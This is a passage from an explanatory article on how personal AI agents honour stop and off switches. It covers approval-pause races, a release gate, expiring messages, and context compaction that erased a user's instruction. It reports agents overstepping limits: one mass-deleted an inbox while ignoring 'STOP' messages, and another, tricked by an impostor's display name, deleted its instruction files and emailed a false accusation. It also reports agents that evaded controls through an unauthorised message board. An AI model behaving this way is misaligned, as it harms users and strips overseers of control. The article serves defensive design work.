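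Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph to find out when this happens. The 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause all ran before the decision. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same branch. Mira would be too late to stop an action in the same step, however fast she answered.

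Khan tested whether real models trigger this fault by giving four models three tasks likely to trigger it. The fault required a model to request a sensitive action together with another tool. When a model did this, Khan's program ran the action in a LangGraph workflow, beside a branch waiting for approval. The action took place during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model.

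Every combined request led to an early action, as expected from the workflow's design. The figure of 215 therefore mainly reflects how often these models combine requests on tasks chosen to encourage it. The rate in ordinary use may be much lower. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up first and then acted one step at a time. In 71 turns that included a sensitive action, neither model combined that action with a lookup, though GPT-4o requested two or more sensitive actions together in nine of its 52 turns.

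Whether a model requests two actions at once depends heavily on the task. When Khan wrote tasks with two separate actions, such as releasing software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Sending an offer and copying in a lawyer is a task of this kind.

Khan also collected 13 public bug reports about these controls, including one about a LlamaIndex job that ran to completion after someone had cancelled it. None described an action during an approval pause, but a user might never notice one.

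### A gate that every message must pass

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that has to admit every outgoing action. Before sending an email, the assistant submits the email's identifier and the job it belongs to. It sends the email only if the gate answers "release". The gate goes through these steps in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the job, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this email, refuse it as a duplicate.
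3. If a person has rejected this email, refuse.
4. If the email needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework still runs tools at the wrong time, but the gate now refuses a tool that resumes after a cancellation. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no action occurred during a pause.

The gate causes little delay. In 20 τ-bench conversations lasting 30 to 40 seconds, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write (an action that changes something) and never more than 3.3. It released all 20 writes the agent submitted, although 20 is too few to rule out an occasional mistaken refusal. In a separate speed test, saving each decision to disk before answering raised the typical delay to 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still negligible for an email.

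All of this works only if nothing bypasses the gate. If a developer adds a text-messaging tool and forgets to connect it to the gate, the tool sends texts whatever Mira has chosen. Khan showed that the Linux operating system can prevent this for anything sent over a network, by blocking the agent's tools from every address except the gate's. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it, instead of sending messages unnoticed.

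If the assistant can't reach the gate, it must not send. Khan confirmed this by shutting down the gate in the middle of a job. After a restart, the gate still refused to release an email it had already released, because it had saved its decisions.

Two gaps remain for Mira. A cancellation might never reach the gate, so the gate, like the gateway that checks fencing tokens, needs a lease or a heartbeat. And a program that pauses after the gate has answered "release" can still send the email minutes later, as in Kleppmann's example. The gate could close this second gap by handing over the email itself, using a mail password that only it holds, as in the heartbeat design. It would then confirm an "off" only after finishing any handover already under way.

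### Why cancelling is only a request

An assistant may also pass work to other companies' services, which its own gate can't control. It can ask those services to cancel, but their replies don't prove that the work has stopped.

Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that cancellation is defined as a request in two common standards: MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which lets agents delegate tasks to one another. A service that receives the request tries to stop, but the task may already have passed its commit point. Zhu and Wang think this definition is sensible, since no service can promise to undo what it has already done.

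The paper gives an example in which all the signs wrongly suggest that a task has stopped. A controller cancels the task, gets a successful reply and withdraws the agent's login token, and the agent's process ends. But a queue elsewhere had already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote worker can still act on it.

Zhu and Wang tested the idea by running 17 cases in a local simulation. In the main cases, a worker scheduled an action, acknowledged a request to cancel, and then tried to carry out the action anyway.

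| What the controller did | Result |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | Late action accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
| Cancelled it and withdrew the permission in the central record | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Did both, and told the receiving service to reject the old permission | Rejected in 2 of 2 |

The receiving service also rejected the late action after a restart, and when the action came from a process started before the withdrawal. The actions were harmless records on one computer, and the results follow from the rules Zhu and Wang programmed. The results show which step stops a late action, but not how often real services let one through.

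Checking each service separately can also miss an email in transit. Suppose the assistant's queue is checked just after it passes an email to a mail service, and the mail service's queue is checked just before the email arrives. Both queues are correctly reported as empty, but the email is still on its way. Zhu and Wang's method gives each transfer an identifier and matches every item sent with a record of what happened to it.

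#### When the evidence is missing

The method has three possible verdicts. "Quiescent" means the old permission can't cause any new action at the services it covers. "Not quiescent" means there is evidence that something is still running. "Indeterminate" means the evidence is missing or contradictory.

The third verdict, "indeterminate", is necessary because some services offer no way to list or block their pending work. The outside signs are then the same whether or not an email is waiting, as with the delivery records in Liu and colleagues' proof. The method returned this verdict in the two test cases with missing evidence, and it never treats a timeout as proof that work has stopped.

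"Quiescent" doesn't mean that no email went out, because a service may accept one after Mira taps "off" but before the change reaches it. Zhu and Wang require a receipt for each such action, so Mira could at least find out which emails were sent.

### Messages that wait too long

The longer a deferred reply waits, the more likely it is that Mira has turned the assistant off, dealt with the matter herself or changed her mind.

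Messages forgotten in a queue can be sent months later. Syniverse is a company that passes text messages between US phone networks. On 14 February 2019, one of its servers failed with texts waiting in its queue. Staff restarted the server on 7 November, 266 days later, and it sent them. The company first counted about 168,000 messages and later said the true number was higher.

People woke up to Valentine's messages from former partners and from people who had since died. The law review article *The Secret Life of a Text Message* argues that the results could have been worse, since evacuation orders or public safety warnings in the queue might have caused panic months later.

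Under its expiry rule, Syniverse normally deletes a text that it has been unable to deliver for 24 to 72 hours, depending on the phone company. Digital Trends reported that the server's failure bypassed this rule. The server couldn't delete anything while it was off, and it evidently didn't check the age of its messages before sending them when it came back on.

Mira's assistant should therefore check the expiry time whenever a reply leaves the queue, even if another program regularly deletes old replies. It should store the expiry as a date and time. A countdown could pause when the machine stops, so a reply with an hour left could stay valid for months.

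The assistant should also check whether Mira or the client has written since it drafted its reply. If so, the reply may contradict what they have agreed, and the assistant can return it to Mira as a draft.

Some operators send old messages on purpose. After the Syniverse incident, Jared Mauch wrote on a mailing list for network engineers about finding emails stuck on other mailing lists and sending them as the senders had intended, sometimes a year or two late. In *all major US carriers received text messages overnight*, Donelan (2019) replied that every commercial organisation should have a schedule for how long it keeps such data. An old post to a discussion list may still interest its readers, but a year-old reply in Mira's name would mostly confuse her client, and she may have withdrawn her permission long before it was sent.

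Replies that wait for approval need a time limit too. Khan added a small program that rejects a held action when its time runs out. In a test with a half-second limit, the gate rejected a late approval. For Mira, the limit might be several hours.

### Sending the same message twice

A retry after a timeout can also send the client a second copy. A client who receives the same offer twice may wonder whether the second replaces the first. Kleppmann counts a repeated email notification as a minor inconvenience, but that judgment fits a newsletter better than an offer.

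The usual protection is an identifier that stays the same through every retry, so the gate can detect a reply it has already released. Khan describes three ways to create one. The developer can name the action, as in "refund for order 512". The program can calculate the identifier from the action's contents, or use a number from the framework if that number doesn't change on each attempt.

An identifier calculated from the contents is risky for an assistant that writes its own text. If the assistant crashes and drafts the reply again, it may choose different words, so the new draft gets a new identifier and the client receives both versions. An identifier based on the client's email, such as "reply to message 8841", avoids this. It would also block a deliberate second reply to the same email, but the assistant would see the refusal and could ask Mira.

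Duplicate protection can wrongly block a reply that was never sent. Suppose the gate releases a reply and the assistant crashes before handing it to the mail server. After the restart, the assistant tries again, and the gate refuses the reply as a duplicate, although the client never received it. The assistant can search Mira's sent mail for the reply's identifier. If the reply isn't there and the mail server has no record of it, the assistant can ask Mira whether to send it under a new identifier. For an appointment reminder, where a second copy does little harm, it could send again without asking, as long as the switch is still on.

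## When the switch is an instruction in a language model's context

Many personal agents have no stored setting that turns a particular action, such as sending messages, on or off. When the user types "don't send anything until I say so" into the chat, that instruction is the only thing stopping the agent from sending.

A language model doesn't remember its earlier steps. Each time it chooses an action, the software around it supplies a text containing the user's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. When the text nears this limit, most agent software compacts it by having a model summarise the work so far, discarding the older text and continuing from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90% to 95%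 of the window. If the summary leaves out Mira's sentence, the model goes on working as if she had never typed it.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked OpenClaw to look through her email. This is the same open-source agent that sent Chris Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent "lost my original instruction" (reproduced in Willison 2026).

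The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she stopped it by killing all the processes on that computer.

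The whole story comes from Yue, since Krebs on Security (2026) and Fortune (2026) also worked from her posts. Fortune wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central put the loss at hundreds of emails. Her screenshot supports her account of the commands and the ignored messages, but it doesn't show what the summary contained. CoClaw, an unofficial archive about OpenClaw, notes that nothing public independently confirms compaction as the cause. Yue wasn't sure of the cause either. She had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

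When she questioned the agent afterwards, it replied that it had violated her instruction. But according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had just brought up the instruction herself, so the reply isn't good evidence that the agent still had the original text.

Yue's agent deleted messages and didn't send any, but an agent can lose the instruction "don't send until I tell you to" in the same way. That mistake is harder to repair, because a deleted email often stays in a trash folder for a while, but nobody can take back a sent one.

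### A replay of the case

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could have this effect. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, a mailbox and tools to list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until the user approved. Once the text passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without giving it permission to delete anything.

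The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary left the instruction out.

The rise from zero to 30 may not be due to compaction alone, because the agent was told to continue only after compaction. In a cleaner comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the same summaries and mailboxes but repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore caused many of the deletions. The remaining 13 sessions show that a model can also disobey an instruction it has just received.

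In one session, the summary also changed the task. Yue's request, as reproduced in the experiment, was for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam.

### Failing open without a decision

An agent built this way fails open even if its builder never decided that it should. The agent has a tool that sends email and a task that calls for sending some. Mira's sentence is an exclusion, in Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, and once it is no longer in the context, nothing forbids the agent from sending.

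A program can also mistake a missing key on a server for permission, but it can detect that the key is missing because it looks the key up. A language model doesn't look up the instruction in its context, so if the instruction is missing, the model receives a shorter text with no error message or visible gap. A rule for unreadable switches therefore never takes effect.

Wording the instruction as a permission wouldn't reliably help. Suppose Mira writes "you may send replies until Friday" and the summary omits it. The assistant still has the sending tool and a list of unanswered emails, and may well treat those as enough reason to send.

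### How often instructions survive

Besides Wang and colleagues and Salle and colleagues, Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often instructions survive compaction. The results vary widely.

| Study | Instructions tested | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 test instructions, each inserted into 50 long conversations in each of three settings | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | 126 rules from real requests to change software | 28.6% at most |
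| Salle and colleagues | 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions | 81% |
| Chen | Rules in scripted office tasks | 88% with a 300-word summary, 23% with a 15-word one |

The 17% figure doesn't describe any particular product. Wang and colleagues made the test hard, usually placing the instruction at the very start of about 100,000 tokens of unrelated material. One of their methods kept only the last five turns of the conversation, so it lost almost everything earlier. GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, kept between 6.7% and 98% of instructions, depending on the setting and the request for a summary. Length also mattered, and in one setting the best methods kept about 90% of instructions when the text was only 10,000 tokens long. This may be why Yue saw no problem with her small test inbox. Marking an instruction as important helped, but no wording guaranteed that it would be kept.

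The 81% figure comes from more realistic material, but it is an average across types of instruction that survived at very different rates. Summaries lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. "Don't send anything until I say so" is in the last group. The sample is small, and when a different model judged the summaries, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%.

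Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a prohibition, though not correctly. A coding agent can also recover a lost requirement by rereading its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Asking for better summaries may not be enough, because the researchers' request for a summary already mentioned constraints that should persist.

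An agent loses more of its instructions when it compacts its text repeatedly. In long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. If every compaction had removed each surviving rule with the same probability, the tenth summary would have left out about 2.9. The loss was probably slower because some models drop rules less often than others. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules on average, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

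#### What agents do after losing a rule

Chen also recorded whether agents then broke their rules. Each session began with a rule, continued with harmless tasks and ended with a request that would break the rule. Seven models never broke a rule in 189 sessions when the full text was available, but they did in 30% of sessions after one compaction.

Three of the rules concerned email: write to nobody outside the company, write only in English, and don't send status reports by email. Violations of these rose by 62, 67 and 43 percentage points. For safety rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing personal data, violations rose by only six points on average. A model would not tend to follow Mira's "off" without the instruction, because she normally wants the assistant to answer email. Chen used deliberately short summaries and only 21 sessions per rule, so the individual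 percentages are rough.

Whether an agent broke the rules depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted on it. When Chen paired three models in every combination, agents working from GLM-5.1's summaries broke the rules in 7% to 13% of sessions, compared with 33% to 93% for those working from summaries by DeepSeek or Claude. If a company switched only the summarising model, it could change how often Mira's assistant obeyed her.

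These figures affect how much the assistant can infer from finding no prohibition in its text. Suppose Mira gives her "off" only as a chat instruction, and it is in force 9% of the time. If summaries lose 36.8% of prohibitions, the probability that she wants mail to go out is about 0.965, just above the 0.952 required for a routine reply. If they lose 75%, as in the inbox experiment, the probability is about 0.931, and the assistant should hold the reply. An offer in a delicate negotiation requires 0.999, so the assistant should hold it in both cases.

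### Stop messages that arrive but wait

By Yue's account, her first instruction was no longer in the agent's context. Her later stop messages may instead have failed because the agent had not read them yet.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, an ordinary new message doesn't interrupt a tool call that is already running. By default, the model receives the message after the running tools finish and before it makes its next decision. The "followup" and "collect" modes hold the message until the agent's whole run ends, while "interrupt" aborts the run. Yue's exact setup isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which of these applied to her.

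A single tool call can contain many actions, as the comment about looping in Yue's screenshot suggests. If Mira's assistant sent 40 replies with one command and read a stop message only after the command had finished, all 40 would already have gone out. If it used a separate command for each reply and checked for new messages between commands, at most one more reply would go out after the stop message arrived.

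Software can also check for stop commands before the model reads them. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw already recognised a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware. A test version numbered for 24 February, the day after her posts, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which match two of her three orders, and allowed exclamation marks at the end (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "Please stop, that's the wrong client" would go to the model. With a stop button that sends a fixed command, a panicking user doesn't have to find the right words.

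### A stop order from the wrong person

An agent that takes orders from a chat can also stop for someone who has no right to stop it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who was using its owner's display name. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights.

Perez took the case from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to find faults in agents running on OpenClaw. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris and talked to people on the chat service Discord. Another researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and gave Ash orders. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash noticed that the researcher's user ID hadn't changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private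 channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the display name as proof of identity.

Ash deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the impostor change its name and reassign control. It is less clear whether Ash shut down. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that it complied with a shutdown, but in their screenshot caption they say only that it started to prepare one. The case shows that this error can happen, but not how often. If Ash did stop, any message it then failed to send for the real Chris was a wrong silence.

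The same disguise could also make Ash send messages. In a later test, a researcher posing as Chris told it to spread a false accusation against a named person, and Ash emailed everyone on its contact list.

The makers of Mira's assistant could require less proof of identity for a pause than for other orders. Perez notes that anyone may press the stop button beside an escalator, and that stopping one is generally safe. Pausing the assistant is similarly safe if it keeps its queue, since Mira loses only time. An order to resume or to delete anything should come from her own account, and ordinary code can check the account's permanent ID. A clinic might want that check for pauses too, because a prankster could otherwise delay its reminders.

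### Restoring the text, saving it or replacing it

The simplest remedy is to restore the instruction after every compaction. When Chen had the software copy each rule word for word back into the text, violations returned to zero in all seven models. The copied rule took up only about 47 tokens. The agents didn't become too cautious either. They completed 99% of 84 permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in the original text.

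This requires the software to identify which sentences are instructions. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each of the user's messages and keep a separate list of instructions, which captured 90% to 95% of them. On test questions with two possible answers, the list raised the share of correct choices from about 54%, barely better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. The software must also remove an instruction from the list when Mira lifts it, or the assistant will stay silent after she tells it to resume.

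A model can still disobey an instruction after its text is restored. In 13 of the 100 inbox sessions, the model disobeyed an instruction that had been repeated. A false message can also override a restored rule. When Chen added a message that falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the rules, violations rose from zero to 17%. Labelling the rule as one that no message could override only reduced violations to 10%.

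As a remedy, Yue's agent saved her requirement in a memory file as a hard rule. OpenClaw loads its main instruction files into the model's context at every turn, so a rule in one of them survives compaction. A file that the software doesn't reload gives much less protection. In Chen's tests, violations rose by 45 points after compaction when the rule came from a memory entry and by 50 points when the user had typed it. They didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the software kept intact. But OpenClaw agents can edit their own instruction files, and the impostor posing as Chris persuaded Ash to delete them.

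A switch moved into ordinary code no longer depends on the text in the model's context. Perez points out that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. To send an email, the model produces a request, and the program with access to the mail account carries it out. If that program checks a stored setting before each send, as the external gate does, an "off" setting blocks the email even if the assistant has lost everything Mira typed. If the program can't read the setting, it uses the default a programmer chose for that case.

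Like the gate, the check works only if nothing bypasses it. Yue's agent acted through typed system commands, so a check built into a separate email tool might not have stopped it.

Code works well for rules such as "send nothing" or "ask me before each send", but it can't easily enforce "don't promise the client a delivery date", because that requires judging what a message means. Instructions like that have to stay in the model's context, where the software can restore them after each compaction.

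Mira may also type "don't send anything until I say so" out of habit, even if she has a real switch. The assistant should then turn the switch off for her, but only her own tap should turn it back on. If the assistant misunderstands her, it wrongly stops sending messages, and she can turn sending back on with a tap.

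## Turning back on, telling the user, and testing

When the connection works, Mira can turn the assistant back on with a tap. After a fault, the assistant has to decide when to trust the switch again, and Mira needs to be able to see what the assistant is doing.

### Waiting for several good readings

A broken connection often works intermittently before it fully recovers. Suppose half of all lookups fail at random for an hour, and the assistant stops at every failure and restarts at every success. With a lookup every 30 seconds, it would stop or restart about 60 times in that hour.

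The usual remedy is to make restarting harder than stopping. The assistant then restarts only after several good readings in a row. If each lookup succeeds with probability q, the average number of lookups needed for k successes in a row is:

(1 − qᵏ) / ((1 − q)qᵏ)

With half of the lookups failing, three in a row takes 14 lookups on average, or seven minutes.

| Good readings required | Stops and restarts per hour | Average wait while half of lookups fail | Extra wait once the fault is over |
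|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 minute | None |
| 3 | 15 | 7 minutes | 1 minute |
| 5 | About 4 | 31 minutes | 2 minutes |

If Mira has the assistant on, it should be replying during all of this waiting. At six replies a minute, a seven-minute wait delays 42 replies and a 31-minute wait delays 186. Requiring three readings seems a fair compromise for routine mail. An assistant that is allowed to rely on an old "on" reading for an hour would hardly ever stop in such a period, because 120 lookups in a row would have to fail. It needs the rule only after the hour has run out, or after a restart with no saved reading.

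Waiting also gives Mira's instruction time to arrive. Suppose the fault cut off her phone too, and the phone saved her "off" to send later. When the network returns, the assistant's first lookup may reach the server before her "off" does. The assistant would correctly read "on" and, if it didn't wait, start sending. If the lookups skip the cache, the next reading 30 seconds later will normally be "off". If they use the cache, two of the three readings could be copies of one saved answer, so the assistant should count only readings with different timestamps.

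An "off" needs no such wait. One valid "off" should stop the assistant immediately, provided its version number isn't out of date.

### When a person should confirm the restart

After an ordinary outage, the assistant can restart without asking Mira. If the setting is still "on" and has the same version number, she has probably left it alone. Asking her to confirm would hold the replies until she looked at her phone. If that took two hours, about 25 replies would wait on a typical day.

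Confirmation is useful when the stored setting may not reflect what she wants, or when the assistant itself was at fault:

- The company has restored the server from a backup, which may have erased an "off" that Mira set after the backup. The assistant can detect this from the version number only if it had already read the "off".
- The server refused access for Mira's account alone. She may have disconnected the assistant on purpose, and a repair by the company could reconnect it without her knowledge.
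- The assistant sent messages while the switch was off, or its check crashed. A new "on" doesn't show that anyone has fixed the fault.

Official advice on restarting mostly concerns agents that have misbehaved. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents with advanced AI, which it calls "super intelligence". It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies or controls. Its examples include unauthorised communications with outsiders. A single stray reply from Mira's assistant would hardly be significant enough, but hundreds might be.

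National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the guide's advice on recovery. The operator should rebuild the system from versions it has verified and check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. The operator should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions, and then record the decision to restart and the risk accepted. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before work resumes.

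That would be excessive after a two-minute timeout, but replaying the incident makes sense however small it was. If the assistant sent 30 emails because it misread a timestamp, its makers should give the repaired version the same timestamp before turning it back on.

An opinion article in Gulf News recommends deciding before an incident who can approve a restart, because technical staff know how to disconnect a system and business staff know what an interruption affects. For Mira's assistant, the company could decide when the software is fit to run, and Mira could decide whether it may write in her name again. If she doesn't answer, the assistant should stay off. Gulf News reports that OpenAI has a similar rule for its most severe monitoring alerts. Staff should pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, so an unanswered page leads to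 a pause.

### What Mira's phone should show

Mira's phone has the same problem as her assistant, because its information about what the assistant is doing comes from another machine and can be missing or old. If the phone shows only "off", Mira can't tell whether the assistant has confirmed that it is off or she has only requested it. The phone should show both what she requested and what the assistant has confirmed, with the time of each.

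| Mira's setting | Latest report from the assistant | What the phone should display |
|---|---|---|
| Off since 3:02 | Running at 3:01 | "You asked for off at 3:02. Not confirmed yet. Sending will end by 3:07." |
| Off since 3:02 | Stopped at 3:03 | "Off, confirmed at 3:03. One reply went out after you tapped." |
| On | Unable to read the switch at 3:20 | "On, but not sending since 3:20. 14 replies are waiting." |
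| On | Running at 3:01, and nothing since | "On. No contact with the assistant since 3:01." |

The deadline of 3:07 comes from the assistant's lease, and the confirmation should come from the gateway that hands over the mail.

The time of the last report matters most when reports stop coming. If Mira's phone still displayed "running" from six hours ago, she would be relying on outdated information about her assistant. Gulf News makes a related point that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over to a business while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

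### Telling her by another route

When a failed lookup silences the assistant, Mira should get a notice, because she could easily miss that her replies aren't going out. A notice sent through the broken server won't reach her, and which route still works depends on what has failed.

If only the link between the server and the assistant has broken, the server can detect that the assistant has stopped checking in and notify her on her phone. If the server has crashed, the assistant can text her through another company, and her phone can also detect that the server isn't answering. If the assistant's own machine has lost its connection, the server has to notify her because the assistant can't. The company therefore needs a way to send notices from each side of the link.

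A notice to Mira is also a message, and the assistant has stopped because it can't confirm that it may send any. If Mira has turned it off, a notice would count as a wrong send under the strict definition. The simplest answer is for the product to say from the start that the switch covers messages to other people and that notices to Mira are exempt. To keep the exemption narrow, a separate piece of code should send the notices, with a limit on their number and fixed wording that the language model has no part in. They should go to an address that Mira confirmed at set-up, from an account that can't write to anyone else.

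An automatic reply telling clients that the assistant is unavailable should not be exempt. It would go to other people in Mira's name, and she may have turned the assistant off so that they would receive no messages.

Mira would also learn to ignore the notices if she got too many, as Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 emails on the morning of its trading loss. If one lookup in 10,000 starts a fault, her assistant will have a fault about every three and a half days. Notifying her of every fault would mean about 105 notices a year, nearly all for faults that ended within minutes. If one fault in 100 lasts ten minutes or more, waiting ten minutes before notifying her cuts the number to about one a year. A clinic might want to know after two minutes and accept more notices.

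The ten-minute rule should apply only when the switch can't be read. If Mira has tapped "off" and no confirmation arrives by the promised time, she should get a notice immediately, since she may believe the assistant has stopped.

### Testing by causing the faults

Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest behaves. Liu and colleagues did this by blocking the connection between a receiver and its gateways, and Khan by shutting down a gate in the middle of a job. The makers of Mira's assistant can do the same with test accounts.

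Suppose the test assistant sends six replies a minute, looks up the switch before each one, and may trust an old "on" for ten minutes. The real limit is an hour, and one test should use it, but the shorter limit keeps the other tests short. Each fault lasts 15 minutes. Testers run each fault twice, once with the switch left on, to count replies wrongly withheld, and once with the switch turned off just after the fault begins, to count replies wrongly sent. After the assistant stops, it looks up the switch every 30 seconds and needs three good readings to restart.

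| Fault | Expected behaviour | Most wrong sends, switch off | Most wrong silences, switch on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the connection to the server | Sends for ten minutes, then queues replies and notifies the user | 60 | 39 late replies |
| Delay each answer to three seconds, with a two-second time limit | Keeps sending, and uses each late answer with its true age | 2 | 0 |
| Serve an old "on" with its original timestamp | Sends until the reading is ten minutes old, then queues | 60, or 0 if the assistant had already read the newer "off" | 39 late replies |
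| Serve nonsense, such as a blank, an error page or the word "false" | Treats the switch as unreadable | 60 | 39 late replies |
| Cut the connection and restart the assistant with no saved reading | Queues everything until the switch is readable | 0 | 99 late replies |
| Turn the switch off with 20 replies queued and no other fault | Stops the queue, and finishes at most one handover | 1 | None, because the switch is off |

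The 39 replies are late because the assistant is silent for the last five minutes of the fault and then waits up to a minute and a half for three good readings. If it restarts with no saved reading, it is silent for all 15 minutes of the fault as well as the wait, so 99 replies are late. Delayed answers from the switch do little harm because a late "off" still arrives. A program that discards every late answer would behave as if the connection were cut, and could send 60 messages it shouldn't, instead of two.

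Some of these tests pass even with 60 wrong sends, because the ten-minute limit allows that many. A 61st would mean the program has broken its own rule. If Mira finds 60 unacceptable, she needs a shorter limit or a send budget.

Testers should never add the number of wrong sends to the number of wrong silences. A combined score could make an assistant look good even if it never sends anything or always ignores the switch, because each of these avoids one kind of error entirely and the tests might include few chances to make the other.

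Testers should take the counts from the test recipients' inboxes, since the assistant's own log may omit an email that went out after a timeout. They should also check that the notice arrived and that the phone displayed the right state. Repeating the tests helps catch faults that depend on timing, but even if 30 runs of a test produce no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

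#### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a broader test, the stand-down drill, in November 2026. An organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access systems and have stopped all activity. The article recommends giving agents no system access until the organisation is sure they will obey.

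It also calls for testing agents while they work as a team. Its example is a security test at OpenAI in July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents were evading their controls, but a team can also miss an "off" without any evasion. If three copies of Mira's assistant share her account, a test of one copy won't reveal that another never received the change.

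After Mira turns her assistant off, the drill would include trying to send a test email from every copy of it, with every password it has. Testers would also look for emails already scheduled with the mail service. The drill should be adjusted so that the assistant loses the ability to send but can still look up her setting. If it had no access to any system, it couldn't read the switch and would never learn that she had turned it back on.

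The people who respond to faults also need practice. Google's *incident management guide* recommends regular exercises, including "Wheel of Misfortune", to keep staff's knowledge up to date and let newcomers learn without risk. NIST, NSA and CISA's guide also recommends drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting.

### What official texts require

None of three prominent official texts gives an agent a specific rule for a stop signal it can't read.

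Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk AI system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An assistant that answers ordinary email probably isn't high-risk under the Act. Where the article does apply, it doesn't specify what the system should do if it can't tell whether anyone has pressed the button. As with door locks, someone still has to decide which state is safe. Perez adds that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when the system may resume.

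The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the advice's central requirement that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. This may mean cutting the agent's network access and its link to the language model as well as stopping its program. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants named people to be responsible for what the agent does. It also suggests repeating critical instructions in case compaction removes them.

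Turner's account of the advice includes no rule for an unreadable stop signal, yet disconnecting an agent can make the signal unreadable. Suppose the company's staff cut the connection between Mira's assistant and its server to stop the assistant. To the assistant, this looks like an ordinary outage. If it can still reach the mail service, it will keep sending until the last "on" it read is too old. Staff who want to stop it immediately have to cut off the mail service too.

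The US guide comes closest to covering the problem. It recommends that organisations write a policy setting out responses to defined scenarios, and build software that enforces the policy automatically. An unreadable switch could be one of those scenarios. According to The Vanguard USA, the guide also calls for shutdown policies for "monitor outages or tampering". A monitor outage is the same kind of failure in reverse, because the people in charge can no longer see the agent. But the guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, and the choice it suggests for them may be too strict for a clinic's reminders.

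Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

#### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

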